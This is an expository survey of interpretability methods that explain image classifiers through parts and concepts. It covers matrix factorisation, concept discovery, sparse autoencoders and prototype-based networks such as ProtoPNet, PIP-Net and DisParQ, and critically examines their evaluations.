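The classic way to learn atoms from pixels is non-negative matrix factorisation, which Lee and Seung applied to photographs of faces in 1999. Write each image as a column of brightness values and put the columns side by side in a matrix X. The method then looks for two smaller matrices, V and H, that minimise

‖X − VH‖²

with no negative number in either. Each column of V is an atom, which is itself a picture. Each column of H holds the weights that rebuild one image from the atoms.

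The ban on negative numbers matters because it stops one atom from cancelling what another has added. Suppose a collection contains three images of four pixels each: (1, 1, 0, 0), with only the top half bright, (0, 0, 1, 1), with only the bottom half bright, and (1, 1, 1, 1). A method that can subtract might choose the atoms (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding half of each gives the first image, and subtracting half of the second atom from half of the first gives the second image, but neither atom isolates a part of the image. With two non-negative atoms, the only exact solution is one atom for the top half and one for the bottom half. The halves get separate atoms because they sometimes appear separately. If every image contained both, a single atom would cover them.

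Lee and Seung's atoms showed mouths, noses and eyes. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), reproduced that result, but also confirmed that a second collection of faces gave atoms that looked like whole faces. The main difference was that the faces in the second collection were less carefully aligned. Hoyer's remedy was to let the user set the sparseness of the solution, with

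sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

for a list x of n numbers. It is 0 when all the numbers are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. For (1, 1, 0, 0) it is about 0.59.

The user can impose sparseness on the atoms, the weights or both. Sparse atoms cover few pixels, and as Hoyer raised their sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75, the badly aligned faces separated into local features. Sparse weights have the opposite effect, because each image can use only a few atoms and each atom must therefore represent more of the image. With sparse weights, Hoyer got whole faces again. An earlier simulation, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, built images from known shapes that included double bars. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so a method that only minimises the error can reconstruct the images without storing it. Storing it helps if the method also penalises active atoms, because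 one double bar then replaces two single ones. The sparseness setting can therefore affect whether a dictionary contains "wheel" or "pair of wheels".

### Explanation Maximization

Apicella and colleagues used Hoyer's algorithm in Explanation Maximization, the 2020 method that produced the sleeves and shoe outlines. It keeps the dictionary V fixed and searches for the weights h that best explain one decision. For an image x that the classifier has put in class ĉ, the paper prints the objective as

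h* = argmax (h ≥ 0) of log Pr(ĉ | Vh) + λ₁‖Vh − x‖² + λ₂S(h)

Vh is the image formed by adding the weighted atoms. The first term is the log probability that the classifier assigns to ĉ for Vh. The second is the squared distance between Vh and the original image, and S(h) measures the sparsity of the weights.

The distance term must be a penalty, −λ₁‖Vh − x‖², because Apicella and colleagues describe λ₁ as controlling how close the reconstruction stays to the input. The plus sign printed before the distance would instead reward a reconstruction for differing from the original. The pseudocode repeats this sign, and the contrastive formula has Vh + x where it should have Vh − x. The plus sign before S(h) is correct if S grows with sparsity, as Hoyer's measure does.

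The search goes as follows:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Add up the atoms to make Vh and show it to the classifier.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the probability of ĉ and bring Vh closer to x.
4. Replace the weights with the nearest set that is non-negative and sparse enough.
5. Change λ₁ by 1%, set λ₂ to 1 − λ₁, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle. When progress stalls, λ₁ shrinks, which shifts the emphasis from closeness to sparsity.

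The explanation shows the five atoms with the largest weights. Apicella and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box, but step 3 requires knowing how the probability responds to each weight. Without access to the network's internals, someone would have to change each weight slightly and query the classifier again. That is practical with 25 atoms but takes a lot of computation with thousands.

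To explain why the class is ĉ and not c, the method runs a second time with c in place of ĉ, and the reader compares the two sets of atoms. When the classifier recognised a handwritten 4, the atoms for "4" showed a horizontal line crossing a vertical one. The atoms for "9" included another horizontal line at the top, which would have closed the loop. For a boot and the contrast class "jumper", the two sets had no atoms in common, which is a correct answer but not a useful one.

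Apicella and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small early network, as the classifier. They trained it once on MNIST (handwritten digits), where it reached 98.86% accuracy, and once on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), where it reached 91.43%. Both collections have ten classes and grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers learned 200 atoms and chose dictionaries with sparseness settings between 0.6 and 0.8 for both atoms and weights. Sparse weights push atoms towards whole objects, which may explain the shoe outlines. With a sparseness of 0.1, no atoms stood out.

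Many of the 200 atoms were near-duplicates, which would have split the credit for a part among them. The researchers grouped similar atoms by k-medoids clustering and kept one representative from each of 25 groups. On ten random inputs, this raised the mean distance between the atoms in an explanation from 2.3 to 2.8. But the researchers had chosen 200 atoms because a preliminary analysis showed that at least 100 components were needed to capture 95% of the variation in the images. A dictionary of 25 atoms can't capture that much, so the explanations are easier to read partly because they leave out more of the image.

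The weights also don't reliably show what the classifier uses. Once Vh looks enough like the original for the classifier's confidence to reach 99%, the first term can increase by only another 0.01, so the weights then depend almost entirely on closeness and sparsity. An atom can get a large weight because it covers much of the picture, whether or not that area affects the classifier's output.

Apicella and colleagues had no criterion or user test to show that the atoms are understandable, and they leave larger images and networks for later work. Besides size, photographs pose another problem because each pixel atom shows something in a fixed place. This suits centred digits and clothes, but a fox's ear can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and angle, and a pixel dictionary would need a separate atom for each possibility.

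### Clustering and factorising the classifier's activity

A trained classifier already provides much of what is needed to match parts across images. In VGG-16, a widely used network, a late layer divides a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each cell with 512 numbers, called activations. Two ears in different places tend to produce similar activations, so a method can look for recurring parts by comparing activations.

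Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, did this by clustering. Their method, ACE, automates the concept activation vectors that the Naples group criticised. The user no longer has to collect pictures of stripes, because ACE finds candidate concepts in the images of the class:

1. It takes 50 images of one class and cuts each with SLIC three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects, parts and textures.
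2. It enlarges each of the resulting 7,250 segments to the classifier's normal input size and records the activations in a late layer.
3. It clusters segments with similar activations and discards the outliers. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
4. It scores each concept by the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction.

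Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the Inception-V3 network, using 100 ImageNet classes. For "police van", the lettering mattered but not the asphalt. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, which a researcher choosing concepts by hand would probably have tested first. The team checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

In a separate test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The arrangement of the parts therefore has little effect on the network's predictions for those classes, and a list of parts without their arrangement leaves out less than it would if it were explaining how a person recognizes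 the image.

Thirty people also judged the concepts. Given six segments, one of which came from a different concept, they found the intruder 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. So people could see very easily that the segments belonged together, but agreed much less on what they showed. (In a later user study, discovered concepts lost to a baseline.)

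Clustering puts each segment in a single group, although a segment may show several things. Suppose the activations for "ear" are (3, 0, 1) and those for "fur" are (0, 2, 1). A furry ear might then produce (3, 2, 2). Clustering must put it in the ear group, the fur group or a new one, whereas factorisation can give ear and fur a weight of 1 each. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced the clustering in ACE with factorisation and called the result ICE. They compared several kinds of factorisation, and the non-negative kind did best on both fidelity and interpretability, in computational tests and with human subjects. Multiplying the two factors approximately reconstructs the activations, so it is possible to measure how much information the concepts lose. *Concept-based Explanations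 using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) names another advantage over ACE, which is that ICE can explain single decisions as well as whole classes.

*CRAFT* (2022) applies the same mathematics to random crops of images. It arranges the activations of n crops in a matrix A and factorises it as A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries. The columns of W are the atoms, and U records how strongly each crop expresses them. For a new image x with activations g(x), the method keeps W fixed and finds the weights u by solving

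min (u ≥ 0) ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖²

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) illustrates *CRAFT* with crops from photographs of parachutes. If a concept is too broad, the method can split it into simpler ones by taking images that contain it and repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer.

### Sparse autoencoders and their readability

Factorisation describes a layer with fewer atoms than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, which have since become the popular tool for this job, use many more. They respond to the observation that one artificial neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has neurons. An encoder turns the activations e into a long list z that should be mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds them:

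z = σ(We + b), ê = Dz + b′

The function σ removes negative or weak values, and the columns of D are the atoms. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖e − ê‖² while keeping z sparse, with either a penalty or a fixed limit on active entries. Each atom is a direction in the network's activity rather than a picture, so a person has to infer what it means from the images that activate it.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network's activity is a sum of nearly independent directions, each corresponding to something people understand. If so, a good autoencoder should find interpretable atoms. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with three kinds of autoencoder, three pretrained vision networks (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three image collections (200 species of birds, 100 ImageNet classes and the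 everyday objects of Caltech-101). Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 12,288 atoms.

To score an atom, they cut its most strongly activating images into a 4 by 4 grid and used one AI model to describe each cell. They gave the descriptions for five images, along with the atom's activations, to a language model, Gemma, which generated an explanation of what the atom seemed to detect. Gemma then used this explanation to predict the atom's activations in ten other images, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation had no predictive value. They averaged the scores over up to 200 of the most active atoms in each dictionary.

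| Autoencoder | Share of atoms active | Reconstruction (R²) | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (penalty on activity) | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (fixed number active) | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks atoms one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

The ranges cover the nine combinations of network and collection. All the autoencoders rebuilt the activations well, yet none scored above 0.5 for readability, so good reconstruction doesn't show that people can understand the atoms.

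The first column suggests that these results are less discouraging than they seem. The vanilla autoencoder, with half of its atoms active, used about 6,000 atoms to describe each image patch, and the TopK autoencoder used about 2,500, so neither was sparse in any useful sense. The matching pursuit autoencoder used about 100 and had the highest average score. The three types differ in other ways too, so sparsity may not be the cause, but the results for the first two are weak evidence of what a well-tuned sparse autoencoder can do.

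Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of readability don't agree. The monosemanticity score, which measures how much the images that activate an atom resemble each other, did not correlate strongly with the language-model score, and the researchers conclude that no single measure is enough. Part of the disagreement may come from their formula for monosemanticity. It multiplies the similarity of each pair of images by how strongly both activate the atom, then divides the total by the number of all pairs. An atom that responds to 1% of the images can score at most about 0.0001, however alike those images are. The formula therefore penalises selective atoms, and the sparsest autoencoders got the lowest values.

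In the final layer of DINOv2, with the bird photographs, the vanilla autoencoder's atoms scored only slightly higher than the network's own neurons (0.35 versus 0.28).

To test whether the language-model score matches human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16. These participants' scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They saw only two atoms, one for branches and one for water, which are easily named background features in a collection of bird photographs. The study does not show that the score works for a beak or an eye, which may fill a small fraction of a grid cell that the captioning model describes as a bird's head. The researchers acknowledge that the captions lose information, so a low score could result from the captions rather than the atom. They also attached no classifier to the networks,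 so the experiment tested how readable the atoms are, not whether they explain a classifier's decisions.

### From parts to wholes

A list of atoms doesn't tell the reader how they relate, for example that one atom for "wing" belongs to another for "bird". In November 2026, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, proposed a way to learn these links. They train one autoencoder on the activations for small patches of an image and another on the network's summary of the whole image. The local dictionary has 8,192 atoms, with 12 active per patch on average, and the global one has 2,048, with 64 active per image. A matrix C, the bridge, then tries to predict the global atoms from the local ones:

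z_G ≈ ReLU(C z̄_L + b)

Here z̄_L is the average activity of each local atom over the image, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The entries of C can't be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. A positive entry C[i, j] means local atom j helps predict global atom i.

Training has three stages. First, the two autoencoders train separately, so that the bridge isn't fitted to atoms that are still changing. The bridge then trains while both autoencoders stay fixed. Finally, the local autoencoder and the bridge train alternately, each adjusting to the other. In the main configuration, 99.5% of the bridge's entries ended up as zero, which leaves each global atom connected to about 40 local ones.

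Benou and Riklin Raviv compared the links with Part-ImageNet, a collection of images in which people outlined 40 kinds of parts from 11 categories, such as the head, body, wing, foot and tail of a bird. For each category and part, they picked the atom that best matched the human labels, then checked whether the bridge joined the right pairs.

| Source of links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
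| Learned bridge | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Atoms that are often active together | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Atoms that are active together more than chance predicts | 0.923 | 0.300 | 0.453 |

Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, recall is the share of correct links that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. These results are for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. With DINOv2, the bridge's F1 fell to 0.741, which was still well above the alternatives. Recall was much lower without the last training stage, at 0.675.

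This is a good result on a narrow test. The 51 atoms it covers, out of 10,240, were selected using the human labels, and none represent backgrounds. The bridge learns whatever predicts the global atom, and water predicts a boat about as well as a hull does, but a link from "boat" to "water" would not have counted as a mistake. In a survey that addressed this more directly, 32 people judged whether highlighted regions were valid parts of a named object. They approved more of the learned links than of links based on atoms being active together, though the survey included only ten of each.

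A concept bottleneck, a classifier whose decision has to pass through a layer of concepts, turns the links into explanations. Here it is a linear classifier whose only inputs are the global atoms. It classified 78.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's activations directly. The reader can trace a decision to a few global atoms and from there to local atoms and their places in the image. But this explains only the new classifier. The one that used the activations directly is similar, but may make different mistakes for different reasons.

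Benou and Riklin Raviv also found that suppressing the atom for "snake body" inside the outline of the snake's body lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random atoms had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the new classifier relies on the atom than a correlation would be.

Naming remains difficult. To test their naming method separately from the autoencoder, the researchers gave it the exact human outlines of the 40 parts and a list of 51 possible names. It chose the right name for 45% of the parts, and for another 20% it chose the name of the whole object, such as "car" for a side mirror. They acknowledge that the links are only as reliable as the atoms. If one atom stands for several unrelated things, so do its links. The results of Chiaburu and colleagues show that this limitation is serious, although the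 local autoencoder here is much sparser than any of theirs.

### Borrowing part names from a few labelled images

People can also name the parts first. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) had the parts labelled on 15% of the images in each class of a bird collection and a car collection. An algorithm then copies the labels to the remaining images. It cuts a new photograph into SLIC segments, finds the most similar labelled photograph, and matches the centre of each segment to a point there. The matching compares activations from several layers of a neural network and favours matches that imply a consistent shift in the object's position between the two photographs. Each segment takes the label at its matching point.

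On Part-ImageNet, which has ground-truth annotations, 84.28% of the labels were correct on average. Accuracy was higher for sports cars (95%) than for Walker hounds (84%), perhaps because dogs change shape more than cars do.

The classifier's role is to determine which segments matter. Rathore and Tadepalli look for minimal sufficient explanations, a term with a precise meaning. A set N of segments is sufficient if the classifier still gives the class at least 90% of its original score when everything outside N is blurred:

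f(x with only N sharp) ≥ 0.9 · f(x)

N is minimal if no smaller set inside it would also be enough. There are too many sets to try them all, since 50 segments have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the method uses beam search, which keeps only a few of the most promising sets at each step. It often finds several such sets for one photograph. For example, the classifier may recognise a bee-eater equally well from its head and wing or from its beak and tail. LIME's single list of scores would not show that these are alternatives.

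Replacing the segments with their labels turns each answer into a rule, such as {head, wing, beak}. To summarise a class, a greedy algorithm picks the rule that holds for the most images, sets those images aside, and repeats this on the rest until the rules cover every image. Rathore and Tadepalli learned the rules on 70% of each class and measured how many of the other images the rules covered. Rules that included spatial relations, such as "head above body", covered more of the birds and cars than plain lists of parts did, but not more of the ImageNet photographs.

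Errors in the labels accumulate in such rules. If each label is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, all three labels in a rule will be right only about 60% of the time. Rathore and Tadepalli also point out that the same rule may hold for several classes. For example, {head, wing, beak} would suit almost any bird. As Tversky and Hemenway's results would suggest, the rule can show which regions were enough for the classifier, but not what about the beak led it to label this bird a bee-eater.

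### Images or activations

Part labels, like hand-drawn segments, leave out whatever nobody thought to mark. If a bird classifier relied on the branches in the background, the branches would appear in the rule only as "background". Pixel dictionaries contain whatever rebuilds the images well, but a classifier may ignore most of that or use something that contributes little to the pixels. Atoms learned from the classifier's activity are closer to what it uses, but people may not recognise them.

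Readers can see when an atom from the activations makes no sense, but they can't easily tell when an atom from pixels or a human label has nothing to do with the decision. A picture of a sleeve, for example, is equally convincing whether the classifier used the sleeve or the outline of the whole garment. The less visible failure is worse for someone checking a classifier for mistakes, which is a reason to start from the activations and accept some unreadable atoms. Starting there makes discoveries like the basketball jerseys possible.

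But learning from the activations doesn't ensure that the atoms cover everything the classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of this, called completeness:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

To measure the accuracy from the concepts alone, they reduce an image's activations to its concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier. If a classifier with 50 classes is right 90% of the time, its concepts alone give 75% accuracy, and random guessing gives 2%, completeness is (0.75 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.83.

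Yeh and colleagues tested concept discovery on artificial images containing up to 15 different shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Each method had to find five concepts, and people named the shape they saw in the image patches closest to each concept. On average, ACE recovered 3.0 of the five relevant shapes and ordinary clustering recovered 3.75. Their own method, trained to maximise completeness, recovered all five. ACE took its concepts from the classifier's own activity but still missed an average of two of the five shapes the classifier depended on. Because Yeh and colleagues designed both the images and the most successful method, the size of its lead may not carry over to photographs, but the other methods did miss relevant shapes in this test.

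The failure can be extreme when the output depends on a combination of features. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if an odd number of ten independent features are present, each with probability one half. Someone who knows whether each of nine features is present can still only guess the output, so nine correct concepts have a completeness of zero. ACE's scoring would also work poorly here, because it measures the effect of moving slightly towards one concept at a time.

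High completeness shows that the concepts carry the information the classifier needs, but not that the classifier organises it in the same way. The small network can recombine the concept scores in complicated ways, so a large enough set of arbitrary directions could also score well. Yeh and colleagues note that a nearly complete set of concepts may still make no sense to people. The classifier may then be relying on something people have no ready concept for, and replacing the atoms with more familiar parts would hide it.

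## Training a classifier to decide by parts

Atoms describe an already trained classifier and can miss features it depends on. The alternative is to build a classifier that must compare the image with a set of parts before producing a score. The explanation is then a record of the calculation, so nobody has to fit a second model to imitate the classifier.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the design that most later ones follow. To identify a bird, ProtoPNet scores how closely regions of the photograph resemble stored examples of each species' head, wings and other parts, then adds up the scores. These stored examples, called prototypical parts, each represent a small patch, whereas activation maximisation produces a prototype of a whole class.

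### How ProtoPNet reaches a score

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. To classify a photograph, the model does the following:

1. A convolutional network, such as VGG-16 without its final layers, describes each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with a list z of up to 512 numbers.
2. The model stores ten prototypical parts for each species, 2,000 in all. Each is a list p of the same length as z. The model computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² between every cell and every prototypical part.
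3. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite.
4. For each prototypical part, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells.
5. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of log(1.1/0.1001), or about 2.40. A squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a perfect match gives 9.21. In one example, the model compared a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with that species' prototypical parts and computed similarities of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. If both have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 to the woodpecker's score.

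The similarity never falls to zero, so parts that match nothing in the photograph also add to the score. Eight poor matches, each with a squared distance of 1, would add 5.5, more than the woodpecker's wing does. A reader who sees only the best two or three matches may miss much of the sum.

### Giving each part a picture

Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues adjust the network and the prototypical parts together. They penalise wrong answers, pull at least one cell of every training photograph towards a prototypical part of the correct species, and push all its cells away from the prototypical parts of other species. The weights in the linear layer stay fixed during this stage, at 1 for a species' own parts and −0.5 for other species' parts.

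After this stage, a prototypical part is still a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. To show the part to a reader, the researchers enlarge the similarity map to the size of that photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

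The third stage refits the linear layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies less on elimination, such as classifying a bird as a woodpecker because it lacks a sparrow's head.

Projection changes the numbers the classifier uses, so it could change the decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypical parts only slightly, it can't overturn a correct decision that has a large enough lead. With ten parts per species, their formula requires a lead of at least 20 · log 2, or 13.9. That is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together, so the theorem covers only very confident decisions.

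### Shared parts in PIP-Net

ProtoPNet's training encourages images of the same class to share prototypical parts, even if the images have nothing visible in common. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with cartoons in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A model could learn one prototypical part that responds to both the sun and the dog. The model would classify the cartoons perfectly, but a reader would struggle to say what the two have in common.

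PIP-Net shares one set of parts among all classes and uses no distances to stored lists. With ConvNeXt as its network, it divides a photograph into a 26 by 26 grid and gives each cell 768 numbers, one per prototypical part. A softmax within each cell pushes the cell towards a single part. Each part's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the image. To score a class, PIP-Net multiplies each presence score by that class's non-negative weight for the part and adds the results. If an ear has a presence of 0.9 and a weight of 4 for "fox", and a tail has a presence of 0.8 and a weight of 5, together they add 3.6 + 4.0 = 7.6 to the fox score.

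Nauta and colleagues first train the model without class labels, on pairs of altered versions of the same photograph that look much the same to a person. For each pair of corresponding cells z′ and z″, the loss is −log(z′ · z″). Suppose there are only two parts. If both versions of a cell give (0.9, 0.1), the loss is 0.20. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), it is 1.71. If both give (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.69, so the loss is lowest when the answers are both consistent and decisive. A second term requires every part to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise the model could assign every cell to the same part.

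The resulting explanations are much shorter. For the birds, PIP-Net used about 495 prototypical parts instead of 2,000, and an average of four supported the predicted species in each photograph. The model can also reject unfamiliar images, because an image without any familiar parts scores close to zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues set the thresholds of a model trained on cats and dogs so that it accepted 95% of pet photographs. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

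The PIP-Net paper tested whether each prototypical part showed one thing by measuring how often its ten closest patches contained the same labelled part of a bird. On test photographs, the average was 46% for ProtoPNet and 65% for PIP-Net when both used a ResNet, and PIP-Net reached 93% with ConvNeXt. More than half of the improvement from 46% to 93% therefore came with the change of network. Before training with class labels, PIP-Net scored 29% with the ResNet and 60% with ConvNeXt. Training with class labels made the parts much more coherent here, which counts against the argument that class labels make parts incoherent.

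Because the score is a sum, someone who finds an unwanted part can remove its contribution by setting its weights to zero. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied the model to medical images in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* and showed that people can correct it when it relies on a shortcut.

### DisParQ and the appearance of parts

A list of parts may explain "dog" without explaining "husky". In October 2026, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, addressed this by recording separately which part is present and what it looks like. They start from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, and leave it frozen, meaning that they don't change any of its numbers. DisParQ processes an image as follows:

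1. DINOv2 describes the image on a 16 by 16 grid. A second frozen network refines this to 32 by 32.
2. DisParQ compares every position with 1,024 prototypical parts and keeps the 16 that match best over the whole image.
3. It assigns each position to the closest of those 16, which divides the image into regions that don't overlap.
4. For each region, it averages the features and subtracts the prototypical part. It then compresses the difference into a code of 16 numbers, each with 64 possible values. The code records how this nose, for example, differs from the standard nose.
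5. A decoder, a small neural network, receives only the map of parts and their codes. It learns to reproduce DINOv2's own summary of the whole image.

None of this requires class labels. To classify images, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the decoder's output. It reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's summary.

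The codes carry a lot of the information. Without them, accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points. Each code describes a part, as "white" does in "white petals", but it has no name. To interpret a code, a reader has to look at other images in which the same part has a similar code.

DisParQ's decoder can also combine parts in complicated ways, so the class score isn't a simple sum over the parts. To measure each part's importance, the researchers have to remove it, run the decoder again and record how far the class score drops. In 25 examples, which used a separate classifier, the four most important parts accounted for 56% to 100% of the sum of these drops. Like LIME, this method explains the decision after the fact, but it removes parts from the model's description of the image, so it doesn't need to paint over the image itself.

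Pardyl and colleagues also tested whether a prototypical part keeps its meaning from one image to another. They took regions that people had labelled, such as a wing, and described each by the mix of prototypical parts inside it. They then searched all the other images for the region with the most similar mix. On Part-ImageNet, the closest match was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time. ProtoQuant, another model with prototypical parts, scored 79.2% without class labels. On the birds, their model scored 36.8% and ProtoQuant 30.9%.

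The rest of the search results were weaker. Mean average precision, which covers the whole ranking, was 30.5% on Part-ImageNet and 9.3% on the birds, where a random order would score 7.1%. A likely reason is that DisParQ assigns the same part of different species to several prototypical parts. PDiscoFormer, which uses class labels and learns only 16 parts for all the birds, scored 38.6%.

### A survey of 120 people

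The researchers then asked 120 people to judge prototypical parts from DisParQ and PIP-Net, and concepts from CFM, a sparse autoencoder that takes its concept names from a fixed vocabulary. Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently a set of patches showed the same feature. Overall, they rated DisParQ significantly higher than PIP-Net or CFM. DisParQ scored higher than both on birds but clearly higher than only CFM on cars, and all three received similarly low ratings on Part-ImageNet.

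In another task, modelled on an earlier test called HIVE, participants saw patches for one part and had to find the matching region in a new image. They could choose one of four marked regions or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region the model had matched. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | All | Birds | Cars | Part-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
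| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

People rated DisParQ's parts as inconsistent on Part-ImageNet, but they did about as well with DisParQ there as on the other collections. Their ratings therefore did not reliably predict whether they could use the parts. Pardyl and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder to judge in such a varied collection.

The sample of parts was much smaller than the sample of people. In the rating task, each method contributed only seven parts per collection, spread over three versions of the survey. The statistical tests show that the results would probably hold for other people, but not that they would hold for other parts.

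### Matches that people cannot see

It is easy to follow how ProtoPNet and PIP-Net add up similarities, but the similarities come from a deep network that is as hard to interpret as any other. ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches have similar features when, and only when, they look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found exceptions in both directions.

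They began with correctly classified photographs in which the model had matched a prototypical part to a sensible place, such as a prototypical head to the bird's head. They then changed the relevant pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, to move the match elsewhere. In one example, the model then matched the prototypical head to the bird's stomach, with even higher similarity than before, and still named the right species.

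For the other experiment, they saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained new models. Test photographs of those species that were compressed in the same way strongly matched the prototypical parts. In the examples shown, the uncompressed originals matched much less strongly, though they look almost identical. The models had learned to rely partly on compression artefacts, but their explanations still showed patches of bird.

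The stomach example requires somebody to tamper with the photograph, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find it very surprising. The JPEG result matters more in practice, because images from two hospitals could easily differ in a similar way. Training on altered images made the models more robust but less accurate.

PIP-Net's training partly addresses this problem by teaching the model to ignore differences that people would ignore. But it covers only the kinds of alteration used in training, and the loss for paired images doesn't stop two things that look different from sharing a part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across PIP-Net parts that lack "conceptual clarity", and proposes adjusting them with the user's help. The DisParQ survey shows that the gap has narrowed but not closed, since people still disagreed with the model about the matching region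 31% of the time.

### Matches that depend on something else

A highlighted patch may also differ from the region that produced the match. With VGG-16, each cell of the 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. But every layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so a cell near the centre depends on a 212 by 212 pixel square, about 90% of the photograph. ProtoPNet might draw its rectangle around the head even though the match depended partly on the body or the branch.

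Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this spatial misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They devised measures for it and a correction that they applied to existing models. Measurement is necessary because a cell can depend on distant pixels in principle but hardly respond to them in practice.

DisParQ produces neater boundaries by assigning every position to exactly one part, but the features at that position already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that their regions therefore don't establish which pixels caused a match.

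Even when the patch is right, a reader can't tell from a picture of one red wing next to another whether the colour, shape or texture matched. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this after training by measuring how much properties such as hue, shape and texture matter to each of ProtoPNet's prototypical parts.

*LucidPPN* (2024) builds the distinction into the classifier. One branch of the network handles colour, and another receives a grey version of the image and handles shape and texture. For each part, the model multiplies the two branches' values and takes the maximum over the image. It then averages the results over the parts of a class. If the wing scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the reader can see that colour lowered the score. Shape and texture remain mixed, as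 they are in DisParQ's codes, which also include colour.

Adding up matches also causes a problem if several prototypical parts show the same thing. Zhu, Fan and colleagues write in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that the parts in such models usually focus on redundant concepts. If three parts showed nearly identical heads, the model would count a bird's one head three times, and the explanation would appear to rest on three pieces of evidence.

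### The price of building parts in

Requiring a classifier to decide by parts can make it less accurate. The table compares each model with a similar one that does not use parts.

| Model and images | With parts | Without parts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19, cropped birds | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-152, cropped birds | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, Part-ImageNet | 85% | 91% |
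| DisParQ with DINOv2, ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| DisParQ with DINOv2, birds | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| DisParQ with DINOv2, cars | 91.0% | 93.2% |

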